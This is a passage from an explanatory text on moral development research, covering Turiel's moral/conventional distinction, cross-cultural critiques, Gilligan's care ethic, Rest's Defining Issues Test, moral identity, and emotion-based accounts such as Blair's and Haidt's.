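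If Turiel was right, the game of marbles was a misleading place for Piaget to start studying moral reasoning. The rules of a game are conventions, so a boy's belief that nobody may change them doesn't show what he thinks about hitting.

### Pushing and pyjamas

Suppose a researcher tells a four-year-old two stories. In one, a girl pushes a boy off a swing. In the other, a boy comes to school in his pyjamas. The child says that both of them did something wrong, which is not very informative, so the researcher asks more questions. These are the typical answers:

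| Question | Pushing | Pyjamas |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be all right at a school in another country? | No | Yes, if people there do it |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him, or it was his turn | It's against the rules, or people don't dress like that at school |

Psychologists call the answers to the second and third questions criterion judgements. The researcher classifies a child's judgement as moral if she thinks the act would be wrong even without a rule, and wrong elsewhere too. It counts as conventional if she thinks a teacher could permit the act and other schools may do things differently. Researchers also check her reasons, because Turiel expected children to justify moral judgements by harm, fairness or rights, and conventional ones by custom, authority or the need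 for order.

Over the next decade, researchers asked children questions like these about hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things, and about chewing gum in class, speaking without raising a hand and calling a teacher by her first name. By age four, most children answered differently about the two groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls this an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Piaget and Kohlberg.

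The comparison between the two stories is essential. A cautious child may say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it because she suspects a trick, but she will then probably say the same about pyjamas. Jambon and Smetana (2017), in *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments*, therefore measured how far each of 101 children aged four to six separated the two. Children whose teachers described them as using aggression to get what they wanted made less of a distinction. Those who lashed out when provoked made more of one. Simply asking whether hitting was wrong revealed no such link with calculated aggression, because nearly all children say that it is. (Adults with psychopathic traits also tend to separate the two kinds of rule poorly.)

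These results suggest that part of the judgement–action gap may come from how researchers measure judgement. However, many children show both kinds of aggression, so the finding depends on separating the two statistically. It also cannot establish that a weaker grasp of morality makes children aggressive.

### Matters of personal choice

Turiel's colleague Larry Nucci added a third domain, for acts that mainly affect the person who does them. A girl may think that her choice of friends or hairstyle is up to her and isn't a matter of morality or convention. The same act can belong to different domains in different settings. Wearing pyjamas on a Saturday morning is a personal choice, but wearing them to school breaks a convention. Researchers also distinguish prudential rules, such as "don't touch the stove", which protect the child who follows them.

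Children seem to work out where the personal domain begins by arguing with their parents. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, reports that four- and five-year-olds already negotiate over things they consider their own business, and reject some adult rules about these things as illegitimate. In adolescence they argue more often, now over clothes, untidy bedrooms and curfews. By six or seven, children in the United States and Canada think that people everywhere have a right to freedom of speech and religion, even where the law denies it.

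The idea that children reason about morality and convention separately also helps to explain how they come to criticise adults' rules, which was difficult to explain with social learning theory. A girl can accept that her father decides when the family eats but think it wrong for him to let only her brother have seconds, even if she has never heard anyone else object.

### Where the distinction comes from

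Turiel thought that children learn about harm and convention from different experiences. A girl who sees a boy pushed to the ground and crying connects this with her own experience of pain, considers why the other child pushed him, and compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. She concludes, without being told, that people shouldn't push. Wearing pyjamas to school hurts nobody, so she can learn that it is wrong only from how other people react.

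Children do have these different experiences. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel visited, victims usually responded to a moral transgression themselves, whereas children mostly left breaches of convention to the teachers, who talked about rules and order. Judith Smetana found a similar pattern among toddlers at home.

Children's bodies also react differently to moral and conventional violations. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students a video of someone either destroying another person's artwork or playing a game wrongly. At every age, viewers' pupils, which widen with arousal, responded differently to the two events, and viewers paid particular attention to the victim. We cannot tell from this whether the arousal helps produce the moral judgement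 or follows from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out gaps in Turiel's account of the reasoning. He does not explain why the girl would rather the boy were unhurt, or how she knows which reasons for pushing are good ones. It also takes a further step to get from "it would be better if he weren't hurt" to "people ought not to push".

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used emotion to fill these gaps. He proposed that children learn both kinds of rule from other people, and that they treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feelings. If so, disgust should have the same effect as sympathy. In 2002 he asked people about Bill, a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Many thought this would be wrong even if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their drink. People who were less easily disgusted were more willing to accept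 it if the hosts allowed it.

Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated this experiment in 2009. In their study, 71 per cent of participants said Bill had affected someone badly, and these participants were more likely to think that the hosts' permission made no difference. When the researchers measured disgust sensitivity two weeks beforehand, it no longer predicted whether people thought such acts would be wrong under different rules, but perceived harm did. These results favour Turiel's view that harm is central. However, Royzman's team explained them by an innate prohibition on harming people, and several philosophers have also used Turiel's findings to defend nativism.

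### How clear the distinction is, and when it appears

Yoo and Smetana (2022) combined 95 effect sizes from 18 studies of 2,707 children, whose average age was just over seven. Overall, the difference between children's responses to moral and conventional transgressions was moderate. It was larger for criterion judgements than for judgements about how unacceptable an act was or how much punishment it deserved. Turiel's theory predicts this pattern, because a child can think that a teacher should punish both pushing and wearing pyjamas, but that only pushing would be wrong without a rule.

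Children distinguished moral rules from conventions more clearly with age. But when Yoo and Smetana analysed each type of judgement separately, age made a difference only to criterion judgements, such as whether an authority could make hitting right. Older children are surer that it could not, but it is less clear that they see a bigger difference in seriousness between hitting and breaking a convention than younger children do.

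The size of the difference also depended on which rules the researchers chose. Unfairness may be a less obvious moral wrong to young children than hitting. In two studies at Michigan State University, four-year-olds did not treat unfairness as a clear moral violation unless the researchers pointed out the harm it caused (DeJong, 2026, *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases*).

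Seriousness might also explain some of the results, because hitting is usually worse than wearing the wrong clothes. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped distinguishing the two kinds of act once they considered both equally serious. One conference paper is not much evidence, but the objection is reasonable, and researchers can test it by comparing a trivial harm with a serious breach of convention.

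*The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* (2026), a study from Munich, tested 93 children at the age of two and a half and again a year later. Puppets broke moral rules by hurting someone or destroying property, and broke conventions by sorting objects the wrong way. At two and a half, children who were strict about one kind of transgression tended strongly to be strict about the other, with a correlation of 0.78. By three and a half, the correlation had fallen to 0.30.

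This looks much like the gradual separation that Piaget and Kohlberg described, though it happens several years earlier than they thought. A high correlation does not prove that the younger children confused moral rules with conventions, since a child could condemn breaking either and still consider harm worse. Two-year-olds may also give the same answer whatever an adult asks. But children's early judgements about convention predicted their later moral judgements fairly well (a standardised coefficient of 0.48, where 0 would mean no prediction), which would be surprising if the two domains developed independently from the start. Children's protests followed a different pattern. Those who objected more to harm at two and a half tended to do so a year later, but their objections to wrong sorting were much less stable.

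### Widows, flags and unseen harm

Turiel's theory implies that people everywhere treat an act as a moral matter only if they think it is harmful, unfair or a violation of someone's rights. In 1987, Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans living near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. Only the Indians condemned a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, or a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. They regarded these acts as serious moral wrongs and seemed to see few rules as mere conventions.

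Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that eating fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that acting on it would offend her husband's spirit. An American who believed these things might condemn the son and the widow too.

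Cecilia Wainryb studied such disagreements more generally in a 1991 paper on what she called informational assumptions. Two people who share a moral concern may reach opposite judgements because they disagree about what an act does or whom it affects. This also happens within countries. In a study she published with Turiel and Carolyn Hildebrandt the same year, many American students who opposed abortion did so because they thought it harmed an unborn child.

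Wainryb's point is persuasive in the widow's case, but it is harder to know how far it extends, because people who already disapprove of an act can usually think of some harm it might do. A believer may have learned that widows must not eat fish long before she learned what harm it was supposed to cause.

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to rule out hidden harms by inventing offensive but victimless acts done in private. In one story, someone cleans a toilet with the national flag. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. The researchers asked 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where it was customary.

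Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as breaches of convention or matters of taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs. Their feelings about a story predicted their judgements better than whether they saw harm in it. Social class made more difference than city, so a richer and a poorer Philadelphian might disagree more than two people of the same class in different countries.

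Domain theorists objected to the questions Haidt and his colleagues had asked. People also punish breaches of convention, so wanting to punish an act does not show that someone considers it morally wrong, and Haidt's team never asked whether an authority could make the acts acceptable. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues corrected this in studies published in 2016 and 2020, which used similar stories, asked about harm, and kept closely to Turiel's criterion questions. Participants still treated many acts as moral wrongs while saying that the acts harmed nobody.

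Turiel had run into a similar problem in the 1991 study. Many American students judged that incest was wrong everywhere, whatever the law said, but justified this by appealing to nature, religion or custom. These were moral judgements by the usual test, but Turiel and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for judgements about harm, fairness and rights. They were entitled to define it that way, but then they could not also present the link between morality and harm as an experimental finding.

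### What children in different countries agree on

Wainryb also criticised Shweder's view of culture. She argued that cultural psychologists treat a society as if it had a single point of view, even though its members disagree and those with little power often resent its customs. For example, a widow in Bhubaneswar may disagree with the men who tell her not to eat fish.

Another problem is that researchers often use stories they wrote for American children in other countries. In *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning* (2022), Haleh Yazdi describes a two-stage method that combines a standard set of questions with others tailored to each culture. The questions included whether an act would be acceptable in a faraway country, or if there were no rule against it. Children in Canada, India, Iran and Korea all distinguished moral from conventional transgressions.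 Yazdi and her colleagues published the research in 2026, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites it as evidence that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. The encyclopedia adds that children differ over whether people may use force to defend their honour or on an authority's orders.

Children also disagree about how flexible conventions are. *Children Consider Who and What When Reasoning about Rule Changes* reports that both Chinese and American children thought nobody could change moral rules, but the Chinese children were less likely than the American children to think people could change conventional ones. In 1987, Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly "moral" answers even about mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name.

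Children in very different places agree that unprovoked harm is wrong whatever the rules are, but they agree much less about which other rules people are free to change. Shweder was at least partly right about those other rules.

### Harms that authority seems to permit

All these critics accepted that harmful acts produce the moral pattern of answers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) questioned this in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They noticed that researchers had always asked about harms familiar from the playground, even when interviewing murderers. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, they also asked about harsher acts. In one story, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses elite soldiers in mock interrogations, leaving bruises or injuries that can last more than a week. In one version the Pentagon has forbidden this, and in the other it has not.

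| Act | Called OK when not prohibited | Called OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing soldiers in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many people also thought it was unacceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor in 2004 but acceptable 300 years ago. A 2015 study by Daniel Fessler and others similarly found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away.

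Kelly and colleagues recruited volunteers online, and in most of their scenarios people's answers depended on which version they read first. The versions with a prohibition also add a second offence, because the sergeant disobeys orders as well as hurting people. Even when no authority forbade the acts, most participants also condemned several of them, and at least 85 per cent thought it wrong to pull hair or abuse prisoners.

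Even so, the results undermine a popular defence of Turiel's test. Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a judgement moral, so some defend the test on scientific grounds. They argue that independence from authority, generality and concern about harm regularly occur together, which suggests that moral judgement is a real psychological category, just as gold's shared properties show that it is a real kind of substance. The philosopher Victor Kumar points out that such a category can have exceptions. But if about half of people let an authority decide whether one person may injure another, researchers need to explain why the properties don't occur together in these judgements when they do in judgements about harm in the playground.

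### When concerns conflict

A domain theorist can answer that the sergeant's case involves more than one concern. Harsh training hurts soldiers now but may save their lives later, and if the Pentagon permits it, people may infer that it works. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb had already limited their clearest moral cases to acts with no strong competing concern. The answer is plausible, but it would be more convincing if theorists always said in advance which cases involved several concerns, because otherwise they can explain away any result that doesn't fit the theory.

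Mixed cases became a large part of the theory, partly because they give children something to learn after the age of four. If a preschooler already knows that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, most of her later moral development must lie elsewhere. She may acquire new knowledge or new concerns, such as political rights. She also gets better at coordination, which means considering several concerns together and deciding what to do when they conflict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children become more willing to make exceptions as they grow older, such as accepting that an unequal division may be fair or that it is sometimes all right not to help.

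Self-defence is one such conflict. In *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (2025), students thought it wrong to hit someone without provocation, but nearly half of those in junior high school believed that a person has the right to hit back. Younger students believed this more often than older ones. Children in an earlier American study judged conflicts involving themselves much as they judged conflicts involving other people, but the Chinese students judged the two differently. They seem to have agreed that hitting is harmful but disagreed about how much weight a right of self-defence should have against that harm.

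A child may also have to choose between being fair and being loyal to a group. In 2011, Melanie Killen and Adam Rutland extended domain theory to such conflicts and called their version social reasoning developmental theory. *Group norms and moral development* (2022), which introduces studies from China, Germany, Turkey, Britain and the United States, concludes that children in all these countries consider moral principles but are also influenced by group membership.

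Children do not always put loyalty to their group first. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which German five-year-olds saw two other children selfishly refuse to let an absent child have a cereal bar. When the five-year-olds heard that the absent child was hungry, they ignored the others' example and gave it to him. The theory can explain this if they gave more weight to his need than to the group. But it could have explained the opposite choice just as easily, since it identifies the concerns that children weigh but not how much weight they give each one.

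Children's judgments about inequality depend on what they know as well as on their sense of fairness. A young child who sees that one family is richer than another may assume the richer family worked harder. As children grow up, they can learn that laws, schools and discrimination also affect who gets what, and those who understand this tend to be more supportive of redistributing wealth. They may have changed their beliefs about the facts while keeping the same idea of fairness, as in Wainryb's account of the widow and the fish.

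## Care, schemas and action: revisions of stage theory, from 1977

Turiel thought Kohlberg had confused two kinds of rule. Carol Gilligan, who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, thought he had overlooked a way of thinking about morality. She wanted to know how people reason about decisions they really have to make, so in the early 1970s she planned to interview students facing the Vietnam draft, but the draft ended. According to Larrabee (1993), in *An Ethic of Care*, Gilligan found another such decision when the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973. She interviewed 29 women who were considering an abortion, and published her conclusions in a 1977 paper and in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*.

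Gilligan thought these women were mainly concerned with looking after people, keeping relationships intact and not hurting anyone. She called this an ethic of care and contrasted it with Kohlberg's ethic of justice, which is about rights and impartial rules. Someone thinking about Heinz in terms of justice might ask whether his wife's right to life outweighs the druggist's right to his property. Someone thinking in terms of care might ask who would look after her if Heinz went to prison, and whether anyone has really talked to the druggist.

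Gilligan claimed that care can be as mature a form of moral reasoning as justice, and that Kohlberg's scoring undervalued care. She also claimed that reasoning from care is more typical of women, although men could do it too. Her claims about maturity and scoring could be true even if women and men reason in the same way.

### Is care missing from the stages?

Kohlberg's scheme places concern for particular people at stage 3, where a good wife or friend acts from kind motives. A woman who thinks hard about what her family needs could therefore score lower than a man who thinks hard about the law.

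Gilligan proposed a separate sequence for women. At the first level, a woman thinks only about her own survival. She then begins to feel responsible for others, and at the second level she believes that being good means sacrificing herself for them to gain their acceptance. Later she asks whether it is honest or fair to ignore her own needs. At the third level, she rejects hurting anyone and regards care as everyone's obligation.

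In a 1984 review that Larrabee reprints, Lawrence Walker objected that the only published support for this sequence was anecdotal. Nobody had followed women over time to see whether they went through the levels in order, or even compared women of different ages. He also thought Gilligan had misread Kohlberg's highest stages. He argued that someone who reasons from respect for persons can pay more attention to the details of a case than someone who applies a rule.

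Other critics agreed that care matters but doubted that there are only two moral orientations. Carol Stack studied black Americans who had moved back to the South. She found that men and women there shared a way of reasoning about particular circumstances that was close but not identical to Gilligan's ethic of care. Some feminists also worried that people who praise women for caring will leave the caring to women.

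Gilligan was right that Kohlberg's theory is incomplete. His dilemmas are about matters like life, law, punishment and authority, so they give people little reason to discuss what friends owe each other. When researchers coded what 50 college students said about three dilemmas, the dilemma strongly affected how much the students talked about justice. But this doesn't show that care develops through the levels Gilligan described.

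### Do women and men reason differently?

Kohlberg's method may have been unfair to women. He built his stages from interviews with boys, and most of the characters in his dilemmas are men. In a 1968 study of 510 students and Peace Corps volunteers, 41 per cent of the women reasoned at stage 3, compared with 23 per cent of the men.

The sex of the characters probably doesn't matter much. Walker found four experiments that varied it, and their results conflicted. In one, men reasoned better about men, and in another, women reasoned better about women. In a third, people reasoned better about characters of the opposite sex, and in the fourth it made no difference.

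Walker then reviewed every study he could find that had used Kohlberg's interview to test for sex differences. Only five of the 41 samples of children and young adolescents, with 2,879 participants, showed a real difference, and girls scored higher in each. Among older adolescents and students, researchers reported differences in 10 of 46 samples. Walker considered three of these unreliable, and the rest did not consistently favour either sex. He concluded that men and women with similar education reach similar stages, at least under Kohlberg's later scoring system. Diana Baumrind disputed his methods.

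Counting significant results is a crude way to review research, because small studies often miss small differences. Later work with a written test gives a better idea of the size of the sex difference. Sex accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores, equivalent to a d of at most about 0.14.

Women may still talk more about care than men do, even though their stage scores are equal. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined the studies that had measured this and found a d of −0.28 for care and 0.19 for justice. By convention, researchers subtract the women's average from the men's (Hyde, 2014), so the minus sign means that women used care reasoning more. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of women use care reasoning more than the average man does, and about 58 per cent of men use justice reasoning more than the average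 woman does.

Gilligan therefore seems to have been right about the direction of the difference, but the difference is much too small to justify talking about a women's morality and a men's morality. Some of it may also depend on whom people are thinking about. In Levine's study of 300 undergraduates, women used more stage 3 reasoning than men about fictitious characters, but the difference disappeared when the dilemmas involved the participant's own mother or best friend. Wark, in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, found no sex difference in moral maturity among 110 undergraduates, but both sexes reasoned at lower stages about personal dilemmas from real life than about impersonal ones.

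### Recognising a good reason

Kohlberg and Gilligan both relied on interviews, and their participants tended to sound like the theory each researcher favoured. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) remark in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls and Gilligan's like feminists. James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on an alternative to interviews since the early 1970s. In his Defining Issues Test (DIT), people read a set of reasons and decide which are important, instead of having to think of their own.

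The original test has six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz. For each, participants say what the character should do, or that they can't decide. They then rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. The considerations for Heinz include "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld" and whether it is only natural for a loving husband to steal for his wife. These are fragments of arguments, and participants have to fill in the rest.

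Each consideration represents a stage. The original score, called P, depends on how highly she ranks the postconventional ones. A later score, N2, also depends on how clearly her ratings separate the more advanced considerations from the simpler ones. Neither score depends on whether she thinks Heinz should steal the drug. A computer can do the scoring, which Kohlberg jokingly called alchemy, so researchers have been able to test tens of thousands of people and, more recently, language models.

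Recognising a reason is easier than producing one. In an interview, a person has to come up with an argument, put it into words and defend it, whereas on the DIT they only have to see that it matters. Rest and his colleagues point out that experts often cannot explain how they solved a problem, and they think that many people likewise understand more about morality than they can explain. This may be why postconventional thinking is less rare on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interviews.

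However, a person can be impressed by an argument she doesn't understand, as some of the adolescents in Rest's earlier research seem to have been. So a high DIT score is good evidence of which considerations appeal to someone, but weaker evidence that she could use them to work out a new case. The test also requires the reading ability of a 12-year-old, so it can't be used to study young children.

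### Three schemas instead of six stages

Rest and three colleagues, Darcia Narvaez, Muriel Bebeau and Stephen Thoma, eventually replaced Kohlberg's stages with schemas, which they thought people form from repeated experience, keep in memory and use to interpret new situations. They proposed three:

- **Personal Interest** (from stages 2 and 3): what matters is what each person stands to gain or lose, and how the actor feels about those close to him.
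- **Maintaining Norms** (from stage 4): society needs clear rules that apply to everyone, and without them there would be anarchy.
- **Postconventional** (from stages 5 and 6): rules should serve ideals that people can share, and anyone may ask whether they do.

As people develop, they rely less on the simpler schemas and more on the advanced ones, but they don't have to abandon any of them completely. This fits the mixture of stages in Kohlberg's own interviews.

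Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, also stopped defining the highest form of moral thinking by Rawls's theory of justice, since philosophers have never agreed on one basic principle. They describe an American commission on research with human subjects whose 11 members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles that justified their decisions. Under their broader definition, a libertarian and a utilitarian can both be postconventional thinkers, but someone who claims to know God's will and allows nobody to question it cannot.

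To test whether the schemas affect how people think, the researchers compared people who strongly favoured one schema with people who mixed all three. Those who favoured one, whichever it was, found it easier to reach a decision, and their decisions fitted their ratings better. But people who strongly preferred Maintaining Norms tended to reach different conclusions about abortion and gay rights from those who preferred the Postconventional schema. These results are what schema theory predicts, but they might also arise because people who fill in questionnaires carefully are more consistent throughout.

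### How good is the test?

DIT scores rise with experience and education, as they should if the test measures moral development. In large samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, education accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. About a dozen studies, covering a total of 755 college students, found a large gain between the first and final years (d = 0.80). Programmes in which people discussed moral dilemmas produced an average gain of 0.41, against 0.09 in comparison groups.

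Students might make these gains because they learn to think better about society, or because they learn which arguments educated people admire. Rest and colleagues report that verbal ability and general intelligence cannot account for the results, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984) questioned an early study that had found that DIT scores followed the order of Kohlberg's stages. Its oldest group consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who might have done well because of their vocation rather than their age. Hofmann and his colleagues tested 234 other people and found no clear order among the stages. The oldest and youngest groups also had almost identical average scores on the scale the researchers derived.

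The move to three schemas partly answers this, because the test no longer has to distinguish stage 5 from stage 6, but it does not explain why age made so little difference. In a later sample of over 40,000 questionnaires, older people tended to favour more advanced schemas (a correlation in the 0.40s), so Hofmann's result may be an exception.

Another objection is that the approach treats liberal politics as moral maturity. DIT scores typically correlate with political attitudes at between 0.40 and 0.65, which is high for psychology. Rest and colleagues reply that two things can be correlated without being the same, as height and weight are. They add that DIT scores still predict the expected outcomes after controlling for political attitudes.

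This is a good answer to the objection that the test measures only politics. It is weaker evidence that a conservative's score shows worse reasoning, because the researchers decided in advance which considerations count as advanced.

### From judgement to action

People with higher DIT scores may behave better. In one review, the scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of behaviour and professional decisions. That is far more than chance would produce, but the relationship could still be weak.

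Augusto Blasi reviewed earlier research on the gap between moral judgement and action in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). He contrasted two views. In one, people act from needs and tendencies that have little to do with reasoning. In the other, moral conduct is essentially rational, so someone who understands what is right should normally do it. Neither can be entirely correct. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* cites Blasi's work to support the point that people who can reason well about morality often fail to act on it. Later meta-analyses found that moral judgement does predict behaviour to some extent, explaining up to about 10 per cent of the variation.

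Blasi suggested that moral judgment is linked to action by moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who she is. A woman who thinks of herself as honest would have to go against her idea of herself to cheat. Someone equally sure that cheating is wrong, but who cares more about being clever or successful, would feel less of that conflict.

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, tested this by combining 111 studies. In the most common questionnaire of moral identity, people read a list of nine traits, such as "caring" and "honest", imagine someone who has them, and say how much they want to be like that person. The average correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was 0.22, so moral identity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.

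People who like to think well of themselves might exaggerate both their moral identity and their good deeds, but this seems to have had only a small effect. The correlation between moral identity and behaviour was 0.25 when people reported on both, and 0.21 when someone else reported or observed the behaviour. It fell to 0.11 in a small group of studies that measured identity indirectly, for instance by reaction times, or tried to bring it to mind before people acted. It also seemed weaker in collectivist countries, though only ten studies came from them.

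Moral identity therefore has some connection with behaviour, but Hertz and Krettenauer found that it predicted behaviour no better than moral judgement or moral emotions did. It also overlaps with those emotions. In *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019) report that it correlates at 0.38 with the emotions people say they generally feel, and at 0.24 with what they feel at a particular moment. Because of this overlap, we can't add the effects of identity and emotion as if they were separate causes.

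### Four ways to fail

Perhaps no single factor predicts moral behaviour well because moral action requires several at once. In 1983 Rest proposed four components. Sensitivity is noticing that a situation affects someone and that one could do something about it. Judgement is working out what would be right. Motivation is putting that ahead of other things one wants. Character is having the courage and persistence to carry it out.

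Suppose Nadia's friends are making fun of a new boy's accent, and she says nothing. She may have failed at sensitivity, because she was enjoying the joke and didn't see that he was upset. If she did see, she may have failed at judgement, by deciding that new pupils ought to put up with some teasing. She may instead have thought that she should speak up but cared more about staying popular, which is a failure of motivation. Or she may have decided to speak up and then lost her nerve when everyone looked at her, which would be a failure of character.

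Nadia's silence sounds the same to the boy in every case, but discussing moral dilemmas would probably help only with the second, and even then it might not help much. If she succeeded at each component four times in five, and the four were independent, she would speak up only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect judgement would raise this to 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how judgement could be necessary for moral action yet only weakly correlated with it.

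A model with four components can explain almost any failure after the event, so researchers need to measure each component separately, as they have done for sensitivity. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity (2011)* combined 19 studies and found that women scored slightly higher, with an average effect size of 0.25, close to that of the difference in care reasoning. Gilligan may partly have been hearing that women are a little quicker to notice when someone needs help, although no one has shown that the two differences have the same cause.

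The model also doesn't explain how the components work together. Some psychologists and philosophers have returned to Aristotle for an answer. *Phronesis and the Knowledge-Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education* discusses the proposal that practical wisdom, which has several components, closes the gap between moral knowledge and action, while moral identity or moral emotion alone does not.

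### What remains of Kohlberg's theory

According to Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley, moral stage theory was once a model for the study of development in general. Its strictest version has not survived. People do not reason at one stage at a time, and Rest and his colleagues said research would have to establish whether everyone develops in the same way. The theory also does not fully explain moral action, as Kohlberg came to accept.

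Rest's group remained constructivists and still thought that adolescents and adults tend to move from accepting society's rules to asking what the rules are for. There is good evidence for this change, especially among people who go to college. They also agreed with Kohlberg that the later way of thinking is better, though this is a philosophical claim.

Kohlberg's theory now seems to cover a narrower subject than he intended. Rest and colleagues distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. They think Kohlberg's ideas are most useful for macromorality. Much of what Gilligan wrote about belongs to micromorality.

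This distinction also makes Turiel's findings easier to reconcile with Kohlberg's, although Rest's group rejected Turiel's idea that morality and convention are separate domains. A four-year-old can know that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and still not know what a legal system is for. When she learns as a teenager that strangers depend on shared rules, she may defend those rules too strictly for a while.

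## Intuition and emotion in moral judgement, from 1995

Turiel thought that a four-year-old works out for herself that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair proposed that she hardly needs to reason about it. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent shows that it has given up, as a dog does by exposing its throat. Blair thought that sad faces and crying have a similar effect on humans, and he called the response the violence inhibition mechanism. When a girl hits a boy and he cries, this mechanism makes her draw back and feel uneasy.

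According to Blair's paper on the *neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a victim's distress acts as a punishment. After a girl has hit a few people and seen them cry, the thought of hitting is unpleasant enough to deter her. Nobody cries when a boy wears pyjamas to school, so the thought of doing that doesn't deter her, and she objects to it only if there is a rule against it.

Hoffman had also started from a child's reaction to distress, but he gave parents a large role in explaining it to her. In Blair's theory, the child needs neither an explanation nor much theory of mind. Blair reported in 1996 that children with autism, who often have trouble working out what others believe, still distinguished moral rules from conventions.

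### What psychopathic offenders say about rules

If this mechanism is what makes harm a moral matter, people who lack it should see little difference between hitting someone and breaking a dress code. Blair thought that psychopaths lack it. Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* lists callousness, little capacity for remorse, superficial charm and poor control of behaviour among the signs of psychopathy.

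In a 1995 study, James Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders Turiel's questions about stories set in a school. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional transgressions in the usual way, but most of the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

The men said that breaches of convention would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would treat hitting as a mere breach of convention. He suggested that the men, who were locked up in secure hospitals, wanted to show that they had learned the rules. If so, they may have been giving the strictest answer available, and we can't tell whether they saw a difference between hitting and breaking a convention.

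Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues changed the task in 2012 to deal with this problem. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half the acts would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to say which half. Prisoners could no longer look good by condemning every act equally, so those who couldn't tell the two kinds apart should have done badly. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

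This result makes it hard to claim that psychopaths cannot know which acts are morally wrong. But a prisoner could pass the new test by knowing what other people condemn, as an atheist can know what a church regards as a sin. Psychopaths may therefore know other people's moral judgements without making the same judgements themselves.

### Why feelings need rules

Shaun Nichols, whose experiment about spitting in a glass tested whether disgust can make a rule seem moral, agreed with Blair that distress matters. But he pointed out that people often see distress, such as that of a child with toothache or the survivors of an earthquake, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Blair's mechanism might explain why children think toothaches and earthquakes are bad, but not why they think it is *wrong* to hit someone.

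For this reason, Nichols thought that moral judgement needs rules as well as feelings. Someone with only the feelings would be sorry for the earthquake victims in much the same way as for the boy she hit. If she had only the rules, she would regard every rule as a convention, which is how Nichols could explain a psychopath who recites the rule against hitting but doesn't much care about it.

Rottman and Young argue that even if a victimless act disgusts a child, she will often not come to see it as immoral unless other people connect her disgust with a moral rule.

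### The social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, makes a broader claim about how people judge, beginning with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, although they don't in the story. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

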